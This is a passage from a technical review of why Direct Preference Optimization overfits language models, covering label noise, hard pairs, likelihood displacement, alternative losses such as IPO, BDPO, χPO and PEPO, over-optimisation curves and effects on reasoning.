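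This result assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real network similar answers share parameters. When Kim and colleagues trained on one pair, the chosen answer became more probable, and so did another answer that resembled it. When they took a training step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen answers became less probable. They attribute this partly to interference between similar answers, so the drop may depend on the mix of pairs as well as on the loss.

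Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering the whole range of answers to be sure of reaching the best model. PPO needs only partial coverage, because it generates its own answers. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty measured on answers sampled from the model. That penalty would distinguish the two models in the table.

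The source of the answers can matter even when the loss stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe training a 1.9-billion-parameter model, built at the video company Bilibili, to refuse unsafe requests. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers. The model assigned this wording very low probability, and training on it made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Using refusals that the model wrote itself, under a suitable system prompt, avoided both problems.

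### The quality of the chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived DPO's optimum directly from the dataset, without assuming that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent distributions, the optimal model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ( share of y among chosen answers / share of y among rejected answers )^(1/β)

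An answer that makes up 6% of the chosen answers and 2% of the rejected ones has a chosen-to-rejected ratio of 3. Its probability before normalisation triples at β = 1 and grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at β = 0.1. An answer that appears only among the chosen ones has an infinite ratio at every β, which is the problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified. The data-based account therefore describes the same optimum as theirs but differs on how much it matters.

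The formula also suggests that the chosen answers limit how good the trained model can become. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the optimum reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. To test how much the quality of the chosen answers matters, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into quality tiers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different combinations of tiers. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figures here are win rates corrected for answer length.

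When the rejected answers were the worst ones, upgrading the chosen answers from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answers were the best ones, replacing the worst rejected answers with second-best ones lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. Using rejected answers sampled from the model itself in 10% of the data added about 5 points when the chosen answers were good and about 2 when they were poor.

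Plain fine-tuning on the best answers alone reached 35.8%. DPO with those same chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected ones reached 37.6%. Much of DPO's performance here came from imitating the chosen answers, so weak chosen answers would produce a weak model even without overfitting in any of the three senses.

Kim and colleagues trained in rounds, each time replacing the chosen answers with the best of several samples from the current model. After two rounds, the model beat one trained on the original data 58.6% of the time, although it had also received an extra round of training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise found that DPO on the model's own answers improved steadily from round to round, while existing methods sometimes got worse.

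### Wrong labels

The clearest evidence about noise comes from deliberately flipping labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped labels among 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes at β = 0.01. A reward model compared the resulting outputs with those from DPO training on the original labels, with a score of 50% meaning equal quality.

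| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO got steadily worse, as the data-based explanation predicts. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a similar decline, with DPO losing 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2 when a fifth of the labels were noisy. The results for the two corrected methods, cDPO and rDPO, are harder to reconcile with the view that infinite targets cause the harm. cDPO has finite targets but did worse than DPO, while rDPO pushes margins apart harder than DPO does and did better. Luo and colleagues gave both corrected methods the true flip rate.

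The two best methods judge each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats every label as possibly correct, flipped or a tie, and uses the pair's margin to estimate which. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w:

P(recorded label) = w · P(model agrees) + (1 − w) · P(model disagrees)

Training on a pair is ordinary DPO at w = 1, has no effect at w = 0.5, and uses the flipped label at w = 0. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly prefers the answer labeled as worse.

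Detecting mislabeled pairs cannot explain all of the improvement. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet it scored just as well. Both methods also beat DPO on the original labels, perhaps because UltraFeedback already contains errors.

Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test misclassifies 27% of labels on pairs with a true margin of 1, and 10% at a margin of 2.2, even with perfect knowledge of people's average preferences. Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, RW-DPO cut DPO's estimation error by about 40% when the flips were random, but by only 21%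 when they depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers.

### Pairs that are too hard

Correct labels can also do harm if the model cannot learn the differences they record. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets. They trained models on half the pairs, measured the DPO loss on the other half, and classed pairs with a high loss as difficult. Difficulty was fairly stable across models, which learned to rank the same test pairs correctly in much the same order over 40 runs.

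Gao and colleagues then trained on the pairs once, in order from easiest to hardest. Performance fell when training reached the difficult pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order. Their method, Selective DPO, used the easiest half of UltraFeedback and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Larger models could use more of the data. The best share was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

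To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, which didn't help. But flipping them all would help only if more than half were wrong. A better test used a reward model to choose which labels to correct, and this gained less than one point on either model. Even so, the difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in the cleaner dataset.

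Difficult pairs and mislabeled pairs are hard to tell apart because both have a high held-out loss, which means that a model trained on other pairs ranks the two answers opposite to the label. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair exceeds the model's capacity, while Luo and colleagues take much the same disagreement as a sign that the label is wrong.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, objected to throwing difficult pairs away. They defined difficulty differently, as a small gap between the ratings that language models had given the two answers. DPO did worse on 5,000 small-gap pairs than on 5,000 large-gap ones. They therefore used DPO for most of UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned the model to imitate the chosen answers in the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. GPT-4.1 judged the results for Llama 3 8B:

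| Test | DPO | Selective DPO | DPO, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the Arena-Hard score fell. The method was also sensitive to the cutoff, and when they used imitation for 18,653 pairs instead of 7,387, the length-corrected score dropped to 6.5%, below DPO's. Selective DPO's advantage appeared only in the uncorrected score, which suggests that longer answers account for much of it here. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their method favours length.

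If training on the same pairs harms a model under DPO but helps it under imitation, the harm comes from the combination of data and loss. This weakens any explanation that blames the data alone.

### A separate β for each pair

Another option is to keep doubtful pairs but vary β. Earlier methods did this by batch or by pair, according to *MixDPO* (2026), which instead treats the strength of preferences as varying randomly across a population. The separate β that He and colleagues gave each pair follows a simple formula, with the size of the difference and the certainty of the label each on a scale from 0 to 1:

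β = 0.03 + 0.27 · size · certainty

A pair with a size of 0.9 gets a β of 0.25 if its certainty is 0.9 and 0.08 if its certainty is 0.2. He and colleagues proved that setting β for each pair differs from giving each pair a fixed weight in the loss, because β also changes how quickly the push, β · σ(−margin), fades. The table shows the push at the two extremes.

| Log-ratio gap between the answers | Reliable pair, β = 0.3 | Doubtful pair, β = 0.03 |
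|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The doubtful pair's push barely fades, so a low β protects the model from a doubtful label only if training stops early enough.

The two wins on four models overstate how well the method performed. He and colleagues chose each winning annotation set-up from at least nine, using results on the test itself, but tried only three values of β for the DPO baseline. Their default set-up, which combined all three annotator models, did slightly worse than the best single β on all three models where they tried it. It still beat randomly assigned values of β on those models, so the annotations contained some useful information.

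### How long training pushes the margin

Li and colleagues trained Bilibili's model with typical DPO settings: one pass over more than 100,000 pairs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1. The learning rate was a tenth of the one they used for ordinary fine-tuning, and it fell smoothly during training on a cosine schedule. Gao and colleagues also trained for one pass, but with β = 0.01.

A simple calculation shows why short training matters. For one pair trained alone by plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, the margin m after t steps satisfies

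m + eᵐ − 1 = c · t

where c depends on the learning rate, on β and on how strongly the network responds. If the margin is 2 after one pass, it is 2.7 after two passes, 4.4 after ten and 6.7 after a hundred. At β = 0.1, these margins correspond to log-ratio gaps of 20, 27, 44 and 67. Widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale shrinking gradients, so real margins can grow faster than this.

Stopping early may also limit how much a model learns from wrong labels. Im and Li cite a 2020 proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak that early stopping makes large neural networks robust to label noise, although the proof does not concern DPO. The usual explanation is that networks first learn patterns shared by many examples and memorise exceptions later.

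However, some experiments do not support shorter training. Luo and colleagues found that a second pass made RW-DPO better at identifying flipped labels, because the margins had become more informative. Gao and colleagues raised and lowered the learning rate, and neither change prevented or delayed the harm from difficult pairs.

Some developers change the reference model instead. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes two such methods. sDPO splits the data into parts and uses the current model as the reference for the next part, while TR-DPO updates the reference during training to counter over-optimisation. Each time the current model replaces the reference, every margin resets to zero. Training also no longer keeps the model close to the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

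### The reply from those who blame the loss

Those who blame the loss can accept almost all of this evidence and still argue that careful data and early stopping only make up for the loss's failure to restrain the model. Better coverage leaves fewer answers unconstrained, but no dataset covers every text a model could write, and HyPO's remedy for poor coverage is to change the loss. Early stopping limits how far the model moves, but that limit depends on the number of steps and the learning rate. Doubling the training data or adding another pass therefore changes the limit even when β, the setting meant to control it, stays the same.

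This reply is strongest against early stopping. It is weaker on coverage, because IPO restores a finite target without constraining the answers that the dataset leaves out. The explanations do make different predictions:

| Experiment | If the loss is at fault | If the data are at fault | If the schedule is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace DPO with IPO on the same pairs, tuning β for each | IPO stays closer to the reference model and loses less quality | Both lose about the same quality | Both hold up in short runs and get worse in long ones |
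| Correct the labels, keep one per pair, and train for many passes | The model keeps drifting and β loses its effect | Quality holds up much better | Quality still falls as passes accumulate |
| Keep DPO but sample new answers from the model | Drift continues on pairs with one label | Most of the harm disappears | Long runs still do harm |

Final scores from one well-tuned run of each method are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because good tuning may end training before any of the problems appear. A useful experiment has to vary β and training length, and measure quality and KL divergence from the reference model throughout training.

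## What training runs on language models show about overfitting

In many DPO training runs, the chosen answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a log-ratio of −10 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one gives a margin of 2, the same as +5 and −15. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, although in the first the chosen answer is about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model.

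The loss allows this fall but does not cause it by itself. If a model stored a separate score for every possible answer, one DPO step on a single pair would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so the chosen answer would always become more probable. In a real network, answers share parameters, so a step that makes one answer less probable can also make similar answers less probable.

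### Why the chosen answer becomes less probable

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute this to an imbalance between the two answers' gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each answer's probability. They calculated that the gradients are inversely proportional to the probabilities. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient on the rejected answer is 100 times as large. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen answer's gradient approaches zero. The "3D" stands for a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, degradation of training into only suppressing rejected answers, and dispersion of the lost probability to answers outside the data.

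They demonstrated all this on a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. Early in training, chosen answers gained probability and rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen answers lost probability too, and the unseen answers gained it. The effect was mildest when the model initially gave both chosen and rejected answers a fairly high probability, as it would if it had written them itself.

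However, the gradient argument is weaker than it seems. Training adjusts parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability, which cancels the explosion in the gradient. In terms of parameters, the DPO gradient gives the two answers' log-probabilities equal and opposite weights throughout training. Another point made by Yan and colleagues still holds, which is that chosen and rejected answers often share tokens and patterns, so suppressing one can suppress the other.

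Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, worked out how the chosen answer's probability falls, an effect they call likelihood displacement. They studied it in the simplest case they could find, in which a model reads one statement and says in a single word whether it agrees. They trained the model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of words, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged across the prompts.

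| Model | Preference trained | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The last row is harmless, although it looks the worst, because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". The OLMo result is the alarming one because training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

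A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a word's score depends on how well that list lines up with the model's internal state. Suppose, to simplify, that each list is a single number measuring agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Raising "No" relative to "Never" then requires moving the internal state up the scale. A move of 1 changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −2, so "No" gains one point on "Never" but loses two to "Yes". Razin and colleagues proved the general version for single words, showing that the words that gain most are those that line up with the difference between the chosen and rejected words. When those two words are similar, the difference may line up with words that nobody intended to make more likely.

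Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one example and also without the prior fine-tuning. It also occurred with IPO, which has a finite target margin, so an infinite target margin can't be the whole explanation.

### Refusals that turn into compliance

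For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Add up the states the model passes through while reading the chosen answer, and call the sum A. Do the same for the rejected answer and call it B. The score is

A · B − A · A

where the dot is the inner product. They called it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the further its chosen answers fell in probability. In groups with low scores, chosen answers became more probable. Simpler measures, such as how many edits would turn one answer into the other, did not predict the fall.

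In a practical test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and the researchers labeled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

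When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less.

This is good evidence for the data-based explanation, specifically that the pairs contained too little contrast. The labels weren't obviously wrong, and breaking ties between two refusals at random gave similar results. But the loss also contributes, because it rewards the gap between two refusals whether or not the model still refuses.

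### Losses that keep the chosen answer probable

The obvious repair is to add a term that rewards the chosen answer directly:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(chosen)

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that α is delicate to set. DPO's push on the chosen answer never exceeds β and shrinks as the margin grows, while the push from the added imitation term is always α. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the imitation push is at least ten times as strong as the preference push. DPO-Positive, a variant, instead adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its original value.

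Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. In the DPO loss, they replace the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

λ · π(b|x) + (1 − λ) · π₀(b|x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability. At β = 0.1, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore adds only 0.07 to the margin and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.659. To lower the loss further, the chosen answer's probability has to rise. Cho and colleagues proved that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability.

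To see the effect over a long run, the researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With DPO, both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable, and the model moved far from the reference. With the imitation term, the probability of the chosen answers approached 100%, but the model again moved far from the reference. BDPO and DPO-Positive made the chosen answers more probable and kept the model close to the reference. The next table shows total scores on IFEval after ordinary training on UltraFeedback. IFEval is a test of 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check.

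| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| DPO with imitation | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. With 541 prompts, the sampling error on a pass rate near 70% is about two percentage points, so the final scores are weaker evidence than the training curves. Cho and colleagues also proved that BDPO's optimum for a single pair gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 and the rejected answer a probability of 0, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the problem as this outcome. BDPO changes the course of training, but one-sided labels still lead to a deterministic optimum.

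Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, went after the missing constraint on absolute probabilities. They showed that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible comparisons, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts:

−β · average of s(y) · log π(y) + ½ · average of KL( ½ ‖ σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) )

Here s(y) is the share of comparisons that answer y wins, minus one half, and r is the implicit reward. The first part raises the implicit reward of answers that win more often than they lose. The second part compares the model's implied odds between two answers with even odds. It is smallest when every answer has the same implicit reward, which means the model still matches the reference model. This part doesn't use the labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled answers too. Ordinary DPO computes it only on labelled answers, which leaves all other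 answers uncontrolled.

Computing it over every text a model could write is impossible. Guo and colleagues instead treat all the unlabelled answers to a prompt as a single answer, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. For preference pairs, their method, PRO, then amounts to DPO with artificial ties between each labelled answer and this combined answer.

In the four-answer example from the discussion of coverage, DPO's loss was the same for the model that stayed close to the reference and the one that nearly always wrote C. At β = 1, PRO's loss on the artificial ties averages 0.76 for the first model and 1.63 for the second, so PRO favours the first.

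In tests on Pythia 6.9B with Anthropic's dialogue data at β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training while their win rate dropped substantially. With PRO, both stayed roughly level. On Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, PRO scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, and DPO scored 18.4%. On IFEval, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. These are each method's best results over a range of β values. Tuning β seems to have restored much of DPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2, where the uncorrected scores were almost equal, but to have improved its ability to follow exact instructions less.

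### How quality rises and falls

Falling probability matters mainly if the model's answers get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the losses DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of β, and they used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones at several points during a single pass through the data.

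As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell. With loose constraints, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The models overfit in the sense that they lost quality while the training loss improved, and this began well before most developers would think of stopping.

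The curves fit a formula that an earlier study had found for RLHF with a separate reward model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

quality = d · ( a − c · log d )

where a and c are constants fitted to the model and data. Quality peaks when log d = a/c − 1. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The resemblance to RLHF suggests that over-optimisation is not peculiar to DPO. Removing the reward model removes one thing to exploit, but the language model still has an implicit reward that is unreliable on answers outside the data.

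Response length accounted for some of the decline, but DPO with a length penalty still over-optimised, and it did worse than standard DPO when kept close to the reference model. Smaller models relied more on length, perhaps because it was the easiest pattern in the data to learn.

In the same experiments, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as chosen answers became less probable, then fell. Some drop in probability is expected, because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before running DPO. If the reference model reproduces those answers well, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, measured on the reference model's answers. This average starts at zero and can only go down as the model changes. The refusal experiments show that the drop can still do harm if the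 probability moves to the wrong answers.

### Whether IPO avoids the decline

If DPO's loss causes the overfitting, IPO should overfit less on the same data, and in the scaling study it did. At the same β, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO, and its performance was less prone to decline. It showed little or no over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes its performance still rose and then fell. β clearly affected the final KL divergence under all three losses, so the theoretical result that β has no effect at DPO's optimum doesn't describe these runs.

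SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, reaches its minimum at a finite margin. The SLiC loss is zero for any margin of 1 or more, so it does not shrink a margin that overshoots, whereas the IPO loss does. Overshooting can happen because all pairs share the network's parameters, so training on one pair can widen another pair's margin long after that margin has reached its target. IPO's correction of overshoot may therefore matter more than its finite target, although the study did not test the two separately.

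The contrast was sharper in a longer experiment. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the same summarisation task, using either DPO's logistic loss or IPO's squared loss, with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. DPO did best at a β of 0.1, while the value of β made no significant difference to IPO.

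Both methods improved at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed, and by 5,000 steps its summaries were bad. IPO peaked at about the same time and stayed near its best level. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell slightly with IPO and sharply with DPO. At the end of training, the average gap between the two log-ratios was 73 for DPO and 5 for IPO.

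Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by curvature, which measures how sharply a loss bends around its minimum. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens as the margin grows, so large changes in the model barely change the loss. At β = 0.1, a gap of 73 gives a margin of 7.3 and a DPO loss of 0.0007. Widening the margin to 9 would lower the loss by less than 0.001, even though the odds between the answers would change by a factor of about 24 million. They proved a bound on the model's distance from an ideal model, and the bound loosens as the curvature falls. The proof requires that the training data cover the ideal model's answers and that the model class contain the ideal model.

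These two studies are the best evidence that the shape of DPO's loss damages language models. They also show that stopping early would have avoided most of the damage, since DPO was still competitive at 2,000 steps. Both studies used summarisation and models that were small even at the time. IPO also does not always beat DPO, and it did far worse on the planning task in the earlier comparison of soft labels.

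IPO also does not control which outputs gain the probability that the two answers lose, because it limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial task in which a network chose among three actions at each step. After training on one preference between two sequences, the network gave substantial probability to sequences other than those two under each of the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses.

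### Penalties that depend on coverage

Another line of work accepts that data will always be patchy and changes the penalty on leaving it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too lenient on rare answers. Their replacement is the chi-squared divergence:

½ · average over the reference model's answers of ( π / π₀ − 1 )²

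Suppose the reference model writes a certain answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained model writes it 10% of the time, with its other answers reduced in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.6, while the chi-squared divergence is about 50. The chi-squared divergence is more informative because a dataset of 10,000 answers from the reference model would contain this answer about once, and an estimate of its quality from one appearance is very unreliable.

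The choice of chi-squared has a statistical justification. Let C be the average of π/π₀ over the answers the trained model writes. C equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, and it measures how thinly the data cover those answers. A reward estimate's average error on the trained model's answers is at most the square root of the product of C and its mean squared error on the reference model's answers. Penalising chi-squared therefore penalises the model for relying on rewards that the data cannot support, an approach that reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism.

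The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever DPO uses log( π/π₀ ), χPO uses

π/π₀ + log( π/π₀ )

and it clips the margin at a fixed bound. For a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal model under a KL penalty can make an answer up to 22,000 times as probable as before. Under χPO's penalty the limit is roughly 11 times. Clipping also means that a one-sided label no longer demands an infinite margin.

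Huang and colleagues proved that χPO's model is nearly as good as any rival model that the data cover well. The error scales with the square root of C/n, where C measures how poorly the data cover the rival and n is the number of preference pairs. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered model it could produce. In one of their examples, every choice of β left DPO either over-optimised or too heavily regularised to improve. This bears on the dispute between loss and data because a dataset with patchy coverage can be enough for one method and not for another.

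The guarantee requires that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can express the optimal model, and that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model. The error bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and getting the best bound requires tuning β to the rival model's coverage, which nobody knows. Huang and colleagues also showed that DPO with an added imitation term lacks such a guarantee for models as complicated as neural networks.

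UltraFeedback does not meet the condition about where answers come from, since GPT-4 and other models wrote them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that does not require that condition. PEPO splits the pairs into two or more parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To generate text, it puts the resulting models' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each answer, and then normalises. If two models give an answer rescaled probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, PEPO uses 0.02. An answer that looks good only because of a quirk in one part of the data therefore gets little weight.

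In their experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, for every base model they tried. PEPO's rose and levelled off once there were enough parts, which meant three for Llama 8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Too many parts hurt, because each model then learned from too little data. The win rates at each method's best point were:

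| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's proof covers only a model that stores a separate probability for every prompt and answer, and its error bound grows with the number of possible answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful for a language model. The main experiments also used a token-by-token shortcut instead of the exact procedure in the proof. The levelling off was observed in experiments, and the theorem gives a reason to expect it but doesn't prove it. In practice, PEPO needs several models to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single set of parameters for further training.

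### Models that misrank their own training pairs

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Angelica Chen, Malladi and colleagues reported what looks like underfitting, nearly the opposite of the problem described above. They checked whether leading preference-trained models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so for fewer than 60% of the pairs in common preference datasets, where random guessing would get 50%.

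This is partly because DPO's loss measures how training changes the two answers' probabilities relative to the reference model, not which answer is more probable. For example, the reference model might give the chosen answer a log-probability of −90 and the rejected answer −50, and training might move them to −100 and −80. The log-ratios are then −10 and −30, so at β = 0.1 the margin is again 2 and the loss on this pair is low. Yet the trained model still gives the rejected answer about 500 million times the probability of the chosen one.

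To reverse the order, training would have to widen the gap between the log-ratios from 20 to more than 40, which means a margin above 4. The pair's weight in the gradient is below 2% by then, so DPO's updates on the pair become small before they correct a large initial error. RLHF might not correct it either. If the true difference in reward is 2, the optimal model under the KL penalty keeps this wrong order, because its odds depend partly on the reference model's. Chen, Malladi and colleagues allowed for that by calculating how many pairs a perfectly optimised model would rank correctly, and real models ranked far fewer correctly.

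So a model can be underfitted by one measure and over-optimised by another. Pairs that start in roughly the right order gain large margins, while those that start far out of order stay that way. Training also shifts probability, through the shared parameters, towards answers in neither group. This shift can't be detected from how the model ranks a fixed set of pairs.

Even a model's accuracy at ranking answers by implicit reward, the quantity DPO does train, is a poor guide to the quality of the answers it writes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no relation between this accuracy and win rate among models of the same size, and training loss did not predict win rate any better. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest gave a worse model than stopping at another point in the run. Early stopping can prevent much of the damage described here,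 but to know when to stop, a developer has to sample the model's answers during training and have a person or an automated judge evaluate them.

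## Whether DPO weakens reasoning

Critics who say that DPO weakens reasoning may mean that the model solves fewer problems in mathematics, logic or programming. They may also mean that it writes less reasoning before its answer, or none. Or they may mean that its answers become less varied, which gives later reinforcement learning fewer different answers to learn from.

Researchers measure accuracy with tests such as GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (secondary-school competition problems) and AIME (a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad). They measure the length of the working in tokens. Two common measures of variety are entropy and pass@k. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt,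 it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

Variety matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. At a 5% success rate, about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer. At 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred do. If an earlier stage of training makes rare correct answers much rarer, reinforcement learning has almost no correct answers to learn from.

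Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of its Llama 4 models, attributes this loss of variety to DPO and supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate sample answers). Meta says both can "over-constrain the model", limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore discarded more than half of its fine-tuning data, which other Llama models had rated as easy, and fine-tuned lightly on the rest. Reinforcement learning came next, followed by a light round of DPO.

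Meta changed the fine-tuning data, the order of the stages and the choice of prompts for reinforcement learning all at once. The post gives no ablation testing these changes separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moving DPO. The complaint is also as much about fine-tuning as about DPO.

### Chat preferences and mathematics

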